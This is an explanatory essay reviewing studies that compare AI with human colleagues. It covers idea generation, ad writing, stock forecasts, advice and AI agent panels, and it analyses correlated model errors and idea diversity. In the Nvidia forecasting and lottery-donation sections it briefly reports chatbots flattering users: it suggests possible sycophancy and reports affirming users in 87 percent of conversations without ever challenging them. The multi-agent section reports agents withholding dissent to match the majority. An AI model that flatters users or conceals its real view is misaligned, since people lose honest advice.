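Pairs without AI were not a very demanding standard either. If the company had asked two people to write separate proposals without AI and kept the better one, it would have averaged 0.56 standard deviations above the baseline, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and the two proposals are independent. That is more than twice the gain from working as a pair. The true figure would be lower, because part of the variation in scores is disagreement among judges, and the company would have to recognize the better proposal. Still, the experiment had no nominal pairs like this, so it cannot show that talking was the best use of two people's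 time.

Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, four of the researchers worked for the company, and another had been its paid consultant. The researchers registered their main questions in advance, and the judges didn't know which arrangement had produced the work they scored, which limits how much these ties could have affected the quality scores. Participants used GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o, and most had little practice with such tools. A person with a current model might do better against a pair than these participants did.

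### Advertisements made with a human or an AI partner

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) compared human and AI partners on a much larger scale. They randomly paired 2,234 people in the United States with either another participant or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures in the same online workspace as a human partner. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many ads as they could. Nobody told them what kind of partner they had, but 94.5 percent of those with the agent guessed correctly.

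People with an AI partner made 50 percent more ads per worker than people in human pairs, about 5.8 compared with 3.8. A human pair still made more ads in total, about 7.6, than one person with AI.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on 7-point scales. Text written with the agent scored 0.32 points higher, while the pictures scored 0.14 points lower. The text also varied less across participants, and people who left more of the writing to the agent tended to produce better and more typical text.

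Ju and Aral then paid to show about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Ads made with the agent did no better or worse than those made by human pairs on clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. For clicks, the margin of error runs from about 6 percent fewer to 4 percent more, so a large difference is unlikely. Each extra point in the text's rating raised the click rate by only about 3.5 percent, and the text of ads made with the agent rated a third of a point higher.

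Because nobody in this experiment worked alone, the agent may have made people faster, or a human partner may have slowed them down. Human pairs spent more of their messages on friendly conversation and reassurance, but in those pairs such messages were associated with higher output, so they were probably not just wasted time. The human partners were strangers with no special knowledge of advertising or of the think tank. For work of this kind, a randomly chosen human partner seems to add little that an AI partner does not, apart from better pictures and more variety.

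### A chatbot in a brainstorming group

The five colleagues in the coffee-machine meeting could also have used a chatbot together. Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, tested this with 24 people from a Japanese university, who brainstormed by text chat in 15-minute rounds on questions such as how to raise a café's sales. In some rounds they worked in threes without AI, in others in threes with a chatbot that offered three ideas whenever anyone asked, and in others alone with the same chatbot.

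Groups without AI produced 17.4 ideas on average. In groups with the chatbot, people produced only 8.1, about 40 percent of the group's list. That implies a total of roughly 20 ideas, so the chatbot mostly replaced human ideas and added few extra ones. The human ideas were no better than those from groups without AI. Participants rated their own effort somewhat lower with the chatbot, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people put in less effort because they thought the AI could do the creative work.

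Two judges rated the human ideas on 7-point scales. People's ideas scored higher when they worked with AI in groups than when the same people worked with AI alone.

| Measure of the human ideas | Group with AI | Alone with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.94 | 3.19 |
| Elaboration (amount of concrete detail) | 4.22 | 3.41 |
| Flexibility (combining different fields) | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Ideas per person | 4.3 | 6.6 |

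People working alone with the chatbot seem to have written more ideas each, though this difference too could be due to chance. Three of them would have about 20 ideas in total, before removing duplicates, compared with about 13 for a group of three. This matches the familiar finding that people list more ideas when they work apart, except that here the longer list contained weaker ideas. Colleagues may have given each other starting points that the chatbot did not.

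These results are suggestive at best. The 24 participants formed only eight groups. The researchers compared the two arrangements on eight measures, and the three advantages for groups would not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone also worked in the same order, first in a group without AI, then in groups with AI, and finally alone with AI, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. Tiredness probably does not explain the drop from 17.4 to 8.1 ideas, because output per person in groups with AI rose again in the third round, on a different topic.

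### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had about 300 managers and executives forecast a share price. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, the participants looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, whose chips power much of modern AI, and privately predicted what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without speaking to anyone. Afterward, everyone could revise their forecast.

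Executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. When the forecasts were checked a month later, the ChatGPT group's revisions had made its forecasts less accurate, while the peer group's had made its forecasts more accurate.

The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, such as $142.37 instead of $142, while the peer group became less likely to. The researchers treat this as a sign of overconfidence, but it is an indirect one, because an executive may have copied the figure from the chatbot's answer. The study could have measured confidence more directly by asking executives for a range they were 90 percent sure would contain the price.

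The optimism may have come partly from language models' tendency to extrapolate rising prices. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that models expect recent trends to continue, although the returns of individual stocks tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were generally too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, so extrapolating from it would raise the forecasts. Sycophancy could also have contributed if executives told the chatbot that they expected a rise.

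The accuracy result depends heavily on how one stock performed. The pattern suggests that Nvidia's price ended up below the typical forecast, so becoming more cautious made people's forecasts more accurate. If the price had jumped instead, ChatGPT could have looked like the better adviser after the same conversations. The finding that ChatGPT made people more optimistic than peers did is more secure than the accuracy result because it does not depend on the price.

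The experiment also lacked a control group of executives who consulted no one. Executives who thought again for a few minutes might have raised or lowered their forecasts anyway, so the experiment cannot show how much of each change came from the conversation. Random assignment supports the comparison between the two groups, whose revisions differed by about $7.30. But executives in the same discussion group influence each other, so 150 of them provide less evidence than 150 independent cases.

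The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. A current model that could look up the latest earnings and analysts' forecasts would give different, perhaps better, advice. The experiment is reasonable evidence that peers can restrain enthusiasm that a chatbot encourages, but weak evidence that peers generally forecast better.

### Advice from a stranger or a chatbot

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included the group that the Nvidia experiment lacked. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. After exclusions, the sample was 572 people, including those who served as advisers.

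People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 from a human adviser, and gave more facts and reasons. It also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 percent.

Yet the advice made no clear difference to how much people gave. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The margin of error runs from about £8 less with the chatbot than with a person to £3 more, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

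Human advisers openly challenged the other person's choice in only 3 percent of conversations, and the chatbot never did. A stranger with nothing at stake has little reason to object to how someone spends a lottery prize. The finance colleague is useful to the coffee-machine manager because the colleague knows the company's accounts and has to live with the budget, and neither is true of a human adviser picked at random. More than a third of the participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI model, although the results were much the same without those participants.

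Earlier experiments with one-way advice had mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite one in which advice encouraging dishonesty made people less honest whether a person or an AI model had written it. In another, which used economic games, people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it.

### Why the results differ

The five experiments had mixed results on whether AI can replace a teammate. The table compares people whose only partner was an AI model with people who worked with at least one other person.

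| Experiment | Task | Better with AI as the only partner | Better with people | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Product proposals | | Choosing the best of five ideas (pairs without AI) | Quality of the final solution |
| Ju and Aral | Advertisements | Ads per worker, text | Pictures, variety | Clicks, cost, reading time |
| Kamada and colleagues | Brainstorming (the groups also had AI) | | Originality, elaboration, flexibility | Ideas per person |
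| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Share-price forecast | | Accuracy | |
| Maier and colleagues | Donation | Opinion of the adviser | | Amount donated |

AI did best when people had to produce something like a proposal or an advertisement. These benefit from relevant detail and clear writing, which a language model supplies in quantity, and the user can discard whatever doesn't help. If a chatbot suggests four weak features for a razor and one good one, the employee develops the good one. But a forecast is a single number, so the user can't discard the weak parts. A fluent but one-sided list of reasons to expect Nvidia's share price to rise makes the forecast worse.

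Other people are useful in forecasting partly because they make different mistakes. Suppose three of the manager's colleagues forecast first-year sales in Poland of 300, 500 and 700 machines, and the company goes on to sell 400. Their errors are 100, 100 and 300, or 167 on average. If they meet and agree on 500, each is off by 100, although nobody has learned anything about Poland. If each instead asks the same optimistic chatbot and raises their forecast by 50, their average error grows to 183, because the chatbot moves everyone in the same direction and brings them no closer together.

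Convergence of this kind probably explains part of the peer groups' improvement in the Nvidia experiment. It cannot explain all of it, because convergence alone would have left their average forecast unchanged, and the average fell by $2.20. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that executives also held back for fear of looking naive in front of others, but they did not test this.

The Procter & Gamble experiment also included a small test of judgment. When participants chose which of their five ideas to develop, pairs without AI picked the one the judges rated highest about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI and 20 percent for a random pick. People with AI still chose better ideas than those pairs did, because they had better ones to choose from. AI therefore improved the ideas people produced but not their ability to judge them, though the researchers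 note that participants may not have used AI when choosing.

Overconfidence is less consistent across tasks. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people without it to expect their solution to rank in the top 10 percent, even though their solutions were better. Many had kept more than three-quarters of the AI model's sentences, and they may have felt unsure about work that was not really theirs. The executives in the Nvidia study, by contrast, made their own forecasts, on a subject where they already had an opinion that the chatbot could strengthen.

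The difference between the results for producing and forecasting may also partly reflect when and how researchers measured success. Experts rated the Procter & Gamble proposals on paper, while the Nvidia forecasts were checked against the market. Whether a new razor will sell is also uncertain, and nobody has reported how the proposals fared in shops. When Ju and Aral tested their ads on the public, the advantage in text that human raters had found made almost no difference. Experts might also give the coffee-machine manager's twelve pages a high score, but the sales forecast in them would still be a guess about Polish cafés. The manager has more reason to ask a few colleagues for their own numbers on the forecast than to ask for help with the rest of the proposal.

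## Whether a panel of AI agents can stand in for colleagues

In a few minutes, the coffee-machine manager could put the Polish plan to three chatbots from different companies, or have one model play a salesperson, a finance director and an engineer who argue about it. INSEAD Knowledge describes a similar proposal from Hamza Mudassir, who runs a start-up in the field. Several AI agents would debate a question such as market entry until they converged, and the company would then test their recommendations on a "digital twin", a computer model of the business.

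A panel of AI agents can raise useful objections to a plan. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people. Letting the agents discuss the plan doesn't reliably solve this. In experiments with a reasoning puzzle, AI groups agreed more readily than human groups, sometimes on wrong answers.

### What independence is worth

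Suppose n advisers each forecast first-year sales. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. If the company averages the forecasts, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent advisers, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent advisers who would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

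Five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

| Advisers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
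| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes, but shared errors weaken votes too. Suppose again that 30 percent of budgets have a serious flaw, and that each of three models approves 80 percent of sound budgets and 40 percent of flawed ones. One model's approval lowers the chance of a flaw to 18 percent. If the models err independently, approval from all three lowers it to 5 percent. But if the three share a single judgment half the time and otherwise err independently, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, unanimous approval lowers it only to 13 percent.

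### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

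Three studies from 2026 applied the effective-number formula to AI "judges", models that classify or grade text. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the models decided how two sentences were logically related. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, they picked the better of two responses. In *SynthAVE*, they checked product labels for online shops.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
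|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 smaller open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so in some of these errors the models may have shared a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

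Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between four and six independent judges on such tasks, roughly twice as many as the models. Those people were strangers who worked separately. Colleagues who have shared an office for years probably make more mistakes in common, so a real team's advantage over the models may be smaller.

The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone, but it did better than those three on a second, harder set of questions. Adding models that make different mistakes can therefore improve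 a panel, unless those models are wrong too often.

Giving one model several roles probably adds less independence than consulting several models. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones. However, Kohli found a much smaller difference between families. A prompt for checking labels may also change a model's answers less than an instruction to think like a finance director.

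Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 percent. Voting cannot correct such failures because it can only select an answer that some member gave. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small count and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure.

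More often, at least one model on the panel has the right answer but is outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A panel is therefore likely to include the right answer among its responses, but majority voting is a poor way to identify it.

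### How groups of AI agents deliberate

Discussion might still lead a group to the right answer if the agent that has it can persuade the others, as people often do in the card selection task. Shao tested whether AI groups behave like human ones by rerunning 100 of the human card-task discussions with AI agents. Each agent started from one participant's first answer and talked to the other agents without seeing what the people had said. In the main experiment, the agents ran on a single DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode.

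In the 45 groups where every human member spoke, 51 percent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 percent for the agents in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but another way of adjusting for silent participants gave almost the same gaps.

The agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. On the standard puzzle, 84 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on the right cards. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. Nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74 percent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

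Shao also ran the standard puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from each other. In chat mode, 31 percent of groups fully agreed without the messages and 87 percent with them, so discussion created most of the consensus. Agreement on a wrong answer also rose, from 5 to 32 percent. In reasoning mode, 91 percent of groups agreed even with the messages hidden, because separate copies of the model had worked out the same answer.

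Shao told the agents to argue from human participants' beliefs, which isn't how a manager would set up a panel. The pattern may also differ for questions of judgment. In a replay of classroom discussions about the ethics of AI in hiring, which covered only five groups, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about a card puzzle with 4,800 discussions of similar puzzles among three AI agents. The study used small models because stronger ones solve the puzzle almost every time on their own. The AI groups followed the majority more than the human groups did, settled on an answer earlier, and less often brought up a card that only one member had chosen.

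When one member started with the right answer, though, AI groups lost it somewhat less often than human groups did. Tak and colleagues count a loss when the group's average final score is below its best member's starting score, which in these groups means that at least one member finished with a wrong answer.

| Starting position | AI groups with a loss | Human groups with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| One member right, the others share a wrong answer | 46% | 53% |
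| One member right, the others have different wrong answers | 51% | 79% |

The human percentages come from only 40 and 56 groups, and the measure puts people at a disadvantage, because one silent member with a wrong answer is enough to count as a loss. But AI agents also abandoned right answers. In 35 percent of the discussions where all three began with the right answer, at least one finished with a wrong one.

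One reason a correct minority loses is that its members don't speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, compared what agents told the group with what they answered when asked separately and assured that nobody would see the reply. Their mathematical model uses three rates:

- c is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
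- a is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- γ is how strongly visible dissent moves agents toward the right answer, after subtracting moves away from it.

In each round, a small correct minority changes in size by a factor of

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The minority grows only if this is above 1, which requires c to be below γ / (γ + a). Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. The minority grows by 14 percent a round if agents withhold their dissent 20 percent of the time, but shrinks by 18 percent a round and eventually disappears if they withhold it 60 percent of the time.

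Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on hidden profiles, which are tasks that split the facts among the agents. The more a team's withholding rate exceeded its threshold, the less the team gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared in Li and colleagues' hidden profiles and in medical cases, but not clearly in a fourth set of tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

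Reasoning models withheld their dissent less often, but they were more likely to privately adopt the majority's answer. They also tended to share clues that supported their own choice and withhold the rest. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. The agents could share at most one clue per round in a fixed format, so a freer discussion might go differently. Still, these results are evidence that models that reason better alone don't automatically make a better team.

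Debate may work better among agents that really differ. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bath, found that debate among deliberately varied models improved their answers to factual questions, even when some of the models were weak alone. Pecher attributes earlier disappointing results to using similar models and encouraging them to cooperate. Tak and colleagues' results partly support this. Mixing models raised their groups' average gain, but only because the starting answers were more varied. A panel of famous names therefore has little to debate if they all start from the distributor plan.

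### When people take advice from several AIs

The manager makes the final decision, so the effect of a panel also depends on how people respond to it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran an experiment in Japan with 348 people, 260 of whom received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. Those given advice answered, read it, and answered again.

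Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks, raising accuracy on income from 70.6 to 73.7 percent and median accuracy on dating from 64 to 68 percent. The number of advisers made no clear difference for reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task. This may be because they more often split three to two, which left people less confident and no more accurate than before they read the advice.

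Agreement within the panel had a larger effect. The table covers people with three advisers whose first answer differed from the panel's majority.

| Task | Switched to the majority: unanimous panel | Switched to the majority: one dissenter | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
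| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong, most people who had first answered correctly gave up their answer, but most kept it when one AI dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the dissent at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the rest in other ways. Following a unanimous panel was also often sensible, since it was usually right.

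However, the advisers were simple statistical models, not chatbots. Each was right in exactly 70 percent of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. The researchers had selected the models to give varied predictions. Chatbots that share more of their errors would be unanimous more often, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. A manager who reacts to three agreeing chatbots as these participants did would be treating about 1.4 independent opinions as three.

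### What a panel lacks

A panel is most useful when the manager can check what it produces, because the manager can then use the best contribution and ignore how many agents agree with it. If one of five agents points out that the budget leaves out import duties, the manager can look them up. It doesn't matter that the other four agents missed the omission or that all five share a training history. The manager can also check a list of permits, or look up a competitor they had never heard of.

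Better models should improve this part, because they draw on more knowledge and make fewer mistakes. But they may not make a panel's agreement more informative, since the most accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors. The problem also arises on questions without right answers. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which several models, asked for advice on workplace problems, favored the options that best matched current buzzwords over those that suited the situation. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, warns leaders not to expect a fresh outside perspective from such advice.

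If every agent works from the manager's description, adding more agents cannot reveal that the warehouse is full. Agents built on a better model might ask who handles spare parts and whether the manager has spoken to them. That would be an improvement, but the agents still could not supply the answer themselves.

This limits what we can conclude from the most favorable experiment. According to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, researchers at INSEAD and Wharton had a board of AI agents and boards of people deliberate on the same business case. The Institute of Directors' *Aye, robot* jokes that the findings might mean human directors are at risk of dying out. But a business case supplies the material in writing and nobody has to run the company afterward, so the experiment tested boards on the work that AI agents do best.

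AI agents have no stake in the outcome, which is a more complicated gap. A model that objected to bad budgets as reliably as the finance colleague does would deserve the same attention, even with nothing to lose. Better models could build such a record if companies tracked which objections proved right. But an agent told to play a finance director would still lack a real director's reason to persist, which is having to explain the losses next year.

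A finance colleague may be able to refuse to sign the budget, but the manager can overrule a private AI panel by ignoring it, however good the model is. A company could give a panel authority using the models it already has. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, for example, made an AI system called SKAI a voting director in October 2025. If the coffee-machine company required an AI review before it released any money, the manager would have to answer the objections, and someone else would have to decide what the reviewers were told.

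## Ways of using AI that keep ideas varied

A team can use AI heavily and still produce varied ideas. In experiments, giving the model a different starting point each time kept most of the variety, and so did having people come up with the main idea before the model wrote anything. Telling a model to make its ideas bolder made them more alike, and having people review AI drafts added almost no variety. Most of the tests used student products, short stories or metaphors, and none followed a team at work.

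### Giving the model different starting points

The easiest remedies change the model's instructions rather than people's habits. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several on the task of inventing products for college students. They scored each pool of ideas as 1 minus its average cosine similarity, so a higher score means more variety. The students' ideas scored 0.773, while GPT-4o's scored 0.679 when the model listed 100 at a time without special instructions.

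| How GPT-4o produced the ideas | Diversity | Share of the gap to the students closed |
|---|---|---|
| With random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts | 0.757 | 83% |
| By solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 | 64% |
| With random constraints, such as folding flat to fit in an envelope | 0.735 | 60% |
| Step by step, revising rough drafts to make them more varied | 0.698 | 20% |
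| With a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 | 7% |
| By making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 | None; the gap doubled |
| One idea per session | 0.452 | None; the gap more than tripled |

The last row approximates a hundred employees each opening a chat and taking the first suggestion. A model writing a long list can avoid repeating ideas, but in a new session it starts with the same ones again. An employee who asks for 20 options and looks past the first few will probably bring the team something less common.

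The personas and constraints gave the model something relevant to work from. The sonnets also made each prompt different, but they had nothing to do with student products and barely helped. Stranger personas, including Martians, did not reliably add variety either. They produced ideas that were further from the students' but similar to one another. The bolder ideas also converged, many on scented products.

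For the student-picked problems, the researchers showed GPT-4o a student's idea, asked for ten other solutions to the same problem, and kept one at random. One student had proposed a high-heeled shoe that converts for walking, so the model could suggest another way to dress up and walk comfortably. Similarly, the engineer at the coffee-machine company could start from the problem that small cafés can't afford repairs.

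These scores measure only variety. They do not show whether the more varied ideas would have sold as well as GPT-4's original ones.

### Other models, several models and longer lists

Switching models can help, but newer models don't always produce more varied ideas. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.756, while o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 0.495 because so many of its ideas were desk organizers. All the models in this test came out by February 2025, but later ones may not solve the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-4o in the fitness experiment.

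Developers can also raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely words appear more often. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased GPT-4o's score from 0.618 to 0.679. Above 1, the text often stopped making sense.

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled 25 ideas from each of four companies' models. The pool scored 0.763, which was not clearly different from the students' score. But the best model scored 0.756 alone, and the four averaged about 0.74, so pooling was only slightly better than choosing a good model. Pooling mainly protects a company that doesn't know in advance which model will keep proposing similar ideas.

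Finally, a company can ask the AI for far more ideas. The researchers measured how far each student idea was from the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell 12 percent, from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711. Both figures measure how well the AI ideas covered the students' ideas, not how varied the AI ideas were.

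Generating 1,000 ideas with AI costs almost nothing, but reading them at 20 seconds each takes about five and a half hours. The groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment had trouble picking the best ideas even from lists of fewer than 30.

### Personas for a group of writers

Giving the AI different personas may also keep people's writing varied when they use its ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which found that AI ideas made people's stories more alike. In the original experiment, every AI idea for a given topic came from the same prompt. Wan and Kalman had GPT-4o write 30 ideas as each of ten invented characters with different backgrounds, interests and styles of thinking. Writers who asked for help received ideas at random from these 300.

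Ideas generated with personas were more varied than ideas from the original prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity was 91.0 for ideas from the original prompt, 87.4 for ideas from one persona and 82.9 for ideas from different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. The least distinctive was Elena, an entrepreneurial North American, perhaps because the model's training text reflects many people like her.

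Wan and Kalman then analyzed 97 stories and found no sign that AI ideas made them more alike. Similarity was 0.49 points lower among writers offered one idea and 0.36 points lower among those offered five. In the original study, it had risen by 0.87 and 0.72 points. The decreases could be due to chance, but increases as large as the original ones are unlikely, because the margins of error extend only to increases of about 0.5 and 0.6 points.

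The experiment had a third as many writers as the original and no group that received ideas from the old prompt, so a newer model or different participants might explain part of the improvement. The analysis covered the stories' variety and vocabulary but not their quality. It's therefore unclear whether the AI ideas still made the stories better.

Random assignment probably matters here, because if six team members could choose from ten personas, several might pick the one that sounded most like a successful entrepreneur. Somebody has to assign the personas, which takes little effort but requires coordination that solitary AI conversation normally lacks.

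### Thinking before consulting a model

People can also think of some ideas themselves before opening the chat. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas alone.

People who thought first had ideas that overlapped less with the model's suggestions, scoring 0.65 on average compared with 0.90 for the others. They also felt more ownership of the result and more confidence in their creativity. They listed more ideas, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.9, but that difference could be due to chance. They took about two minutes longer than the others, who spent just under ten minutes on the task.

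This is weaker evidence for variety than it appears. The overlap score, as Qin and colleagues describe it, rises with the number of suggestions a person requests, so it partly measures how much people used the model. The ideas within each person's list were not clearly more varied when they thought first. The researchers also did not compare lists across people, which would show whether a team's ideas stay varied. Lists that borrow less from a model probably overlap less with each other, but this experiment can't confirm that.

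Thinking first may also do little to keep ideas varied if the model then does most of the writing. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) describes an experiment in which everyone had up to five minutes to outline a short story before half of them got access to AI. The stories written with AI were still more alike than the others on most measures of meaning and style. Ninety-one percent of the people with AI had asked it for at least one complete draft.

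### Letting people supply the ideas

Under a stricter rule, people supply the idea and the model helps only with the presentation. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested this with 644 people, about half of them non-native speakers of English. Participants described experiences such as sitting through a boring class, each with a metaphor ("It feels like...") and an explanation ("This is because...").

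Some participants wrote both the metaphor and the explanation without help. Others saw five AI suggestions for both parts before they wrote anything. The rest wrote the metaphor without help and then saw five AI suggestions for the explanation. The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the others in its pool, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
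|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Suggested explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-suggested metaphors made both native and non-native speakers' metaphors less varied. Without AI, the non-native speakers, who had 34 native languages between them, wrote more varied metaphors than the native speakers. With AI suggestions, the difference between the groups was too small to detect, but the test of whether it had shrunk was inconclusive.

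When AI suggested only explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, which is unsurprising because people wrote each metaphor before seeing any suggestions for it. But when Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, this group's answers were also more alike than the unaided ones, and no more varied than those of people who had seen suggested metaphors. The model seems to have reduced variety in whichever part it helped to write. This may be acceptable in a business plan if the model helps only with the wording, because five plans in the same polished prose can still describe five different routes into Poland.

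Non-native English speakers who used AI could also work in their own language and have the model translate the result. The 37 percent who did so wrote slightly more varied metaphors than those who used English. Participants chose the language themselves, so the evidence is tentative, but an international team could easily try it.

The arrangement that protected variety benefited individual writers less. On a scale from 0 to 100, suggested metaphors raised judges' scores for aptness and explanation by three to four points in both language groups, while suggested explanations raised ratings only for native speakers. Employees whose bosses judge each plan separately therefore have a reason to take the model's ideas.

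AI can also help by asking questions. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a model that asked people questions broadened the range of their ideas, while one that made suggestions narrowed it on one task but not on another.

### Simulating the people instead

Dong and Yakura also tested whether AI could replace the writers. They gave three models each participant's age, education, first language and other details, and had the models write metaphors as that person. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool, including those from people who had seen suggested metaphors. The most varied simulated pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about three-quarters of the variety of the pool from unaided people. Raising the temperature did not close the gap without damaging the text. At the highest setting, one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words was gibberish.

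This seems to conflict with the product study, in which random personas nearly matched the students. One likely reason is that the product personas wrote long lists, while each simulated writer gave only one metaphor per topic. GPT-4o also did worst in the product study when it gave one idea per session. The tasks also differed. A description of someone's age and schooling may suggest fewer ideas than a description of a nurse's night shift.

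Dong and Yakura argue that spreading users across AI companies does not restore variety either. They cite the similarity between different companies' models, and their finding that all three models they tested produced less variety than people did. But they compared each model with people separately, whereas Terwiesch and colleagues measured the variety of ideas pooled from several models. Mixing models still seems worth doing, though it is a poor replacement for a varied group of people.

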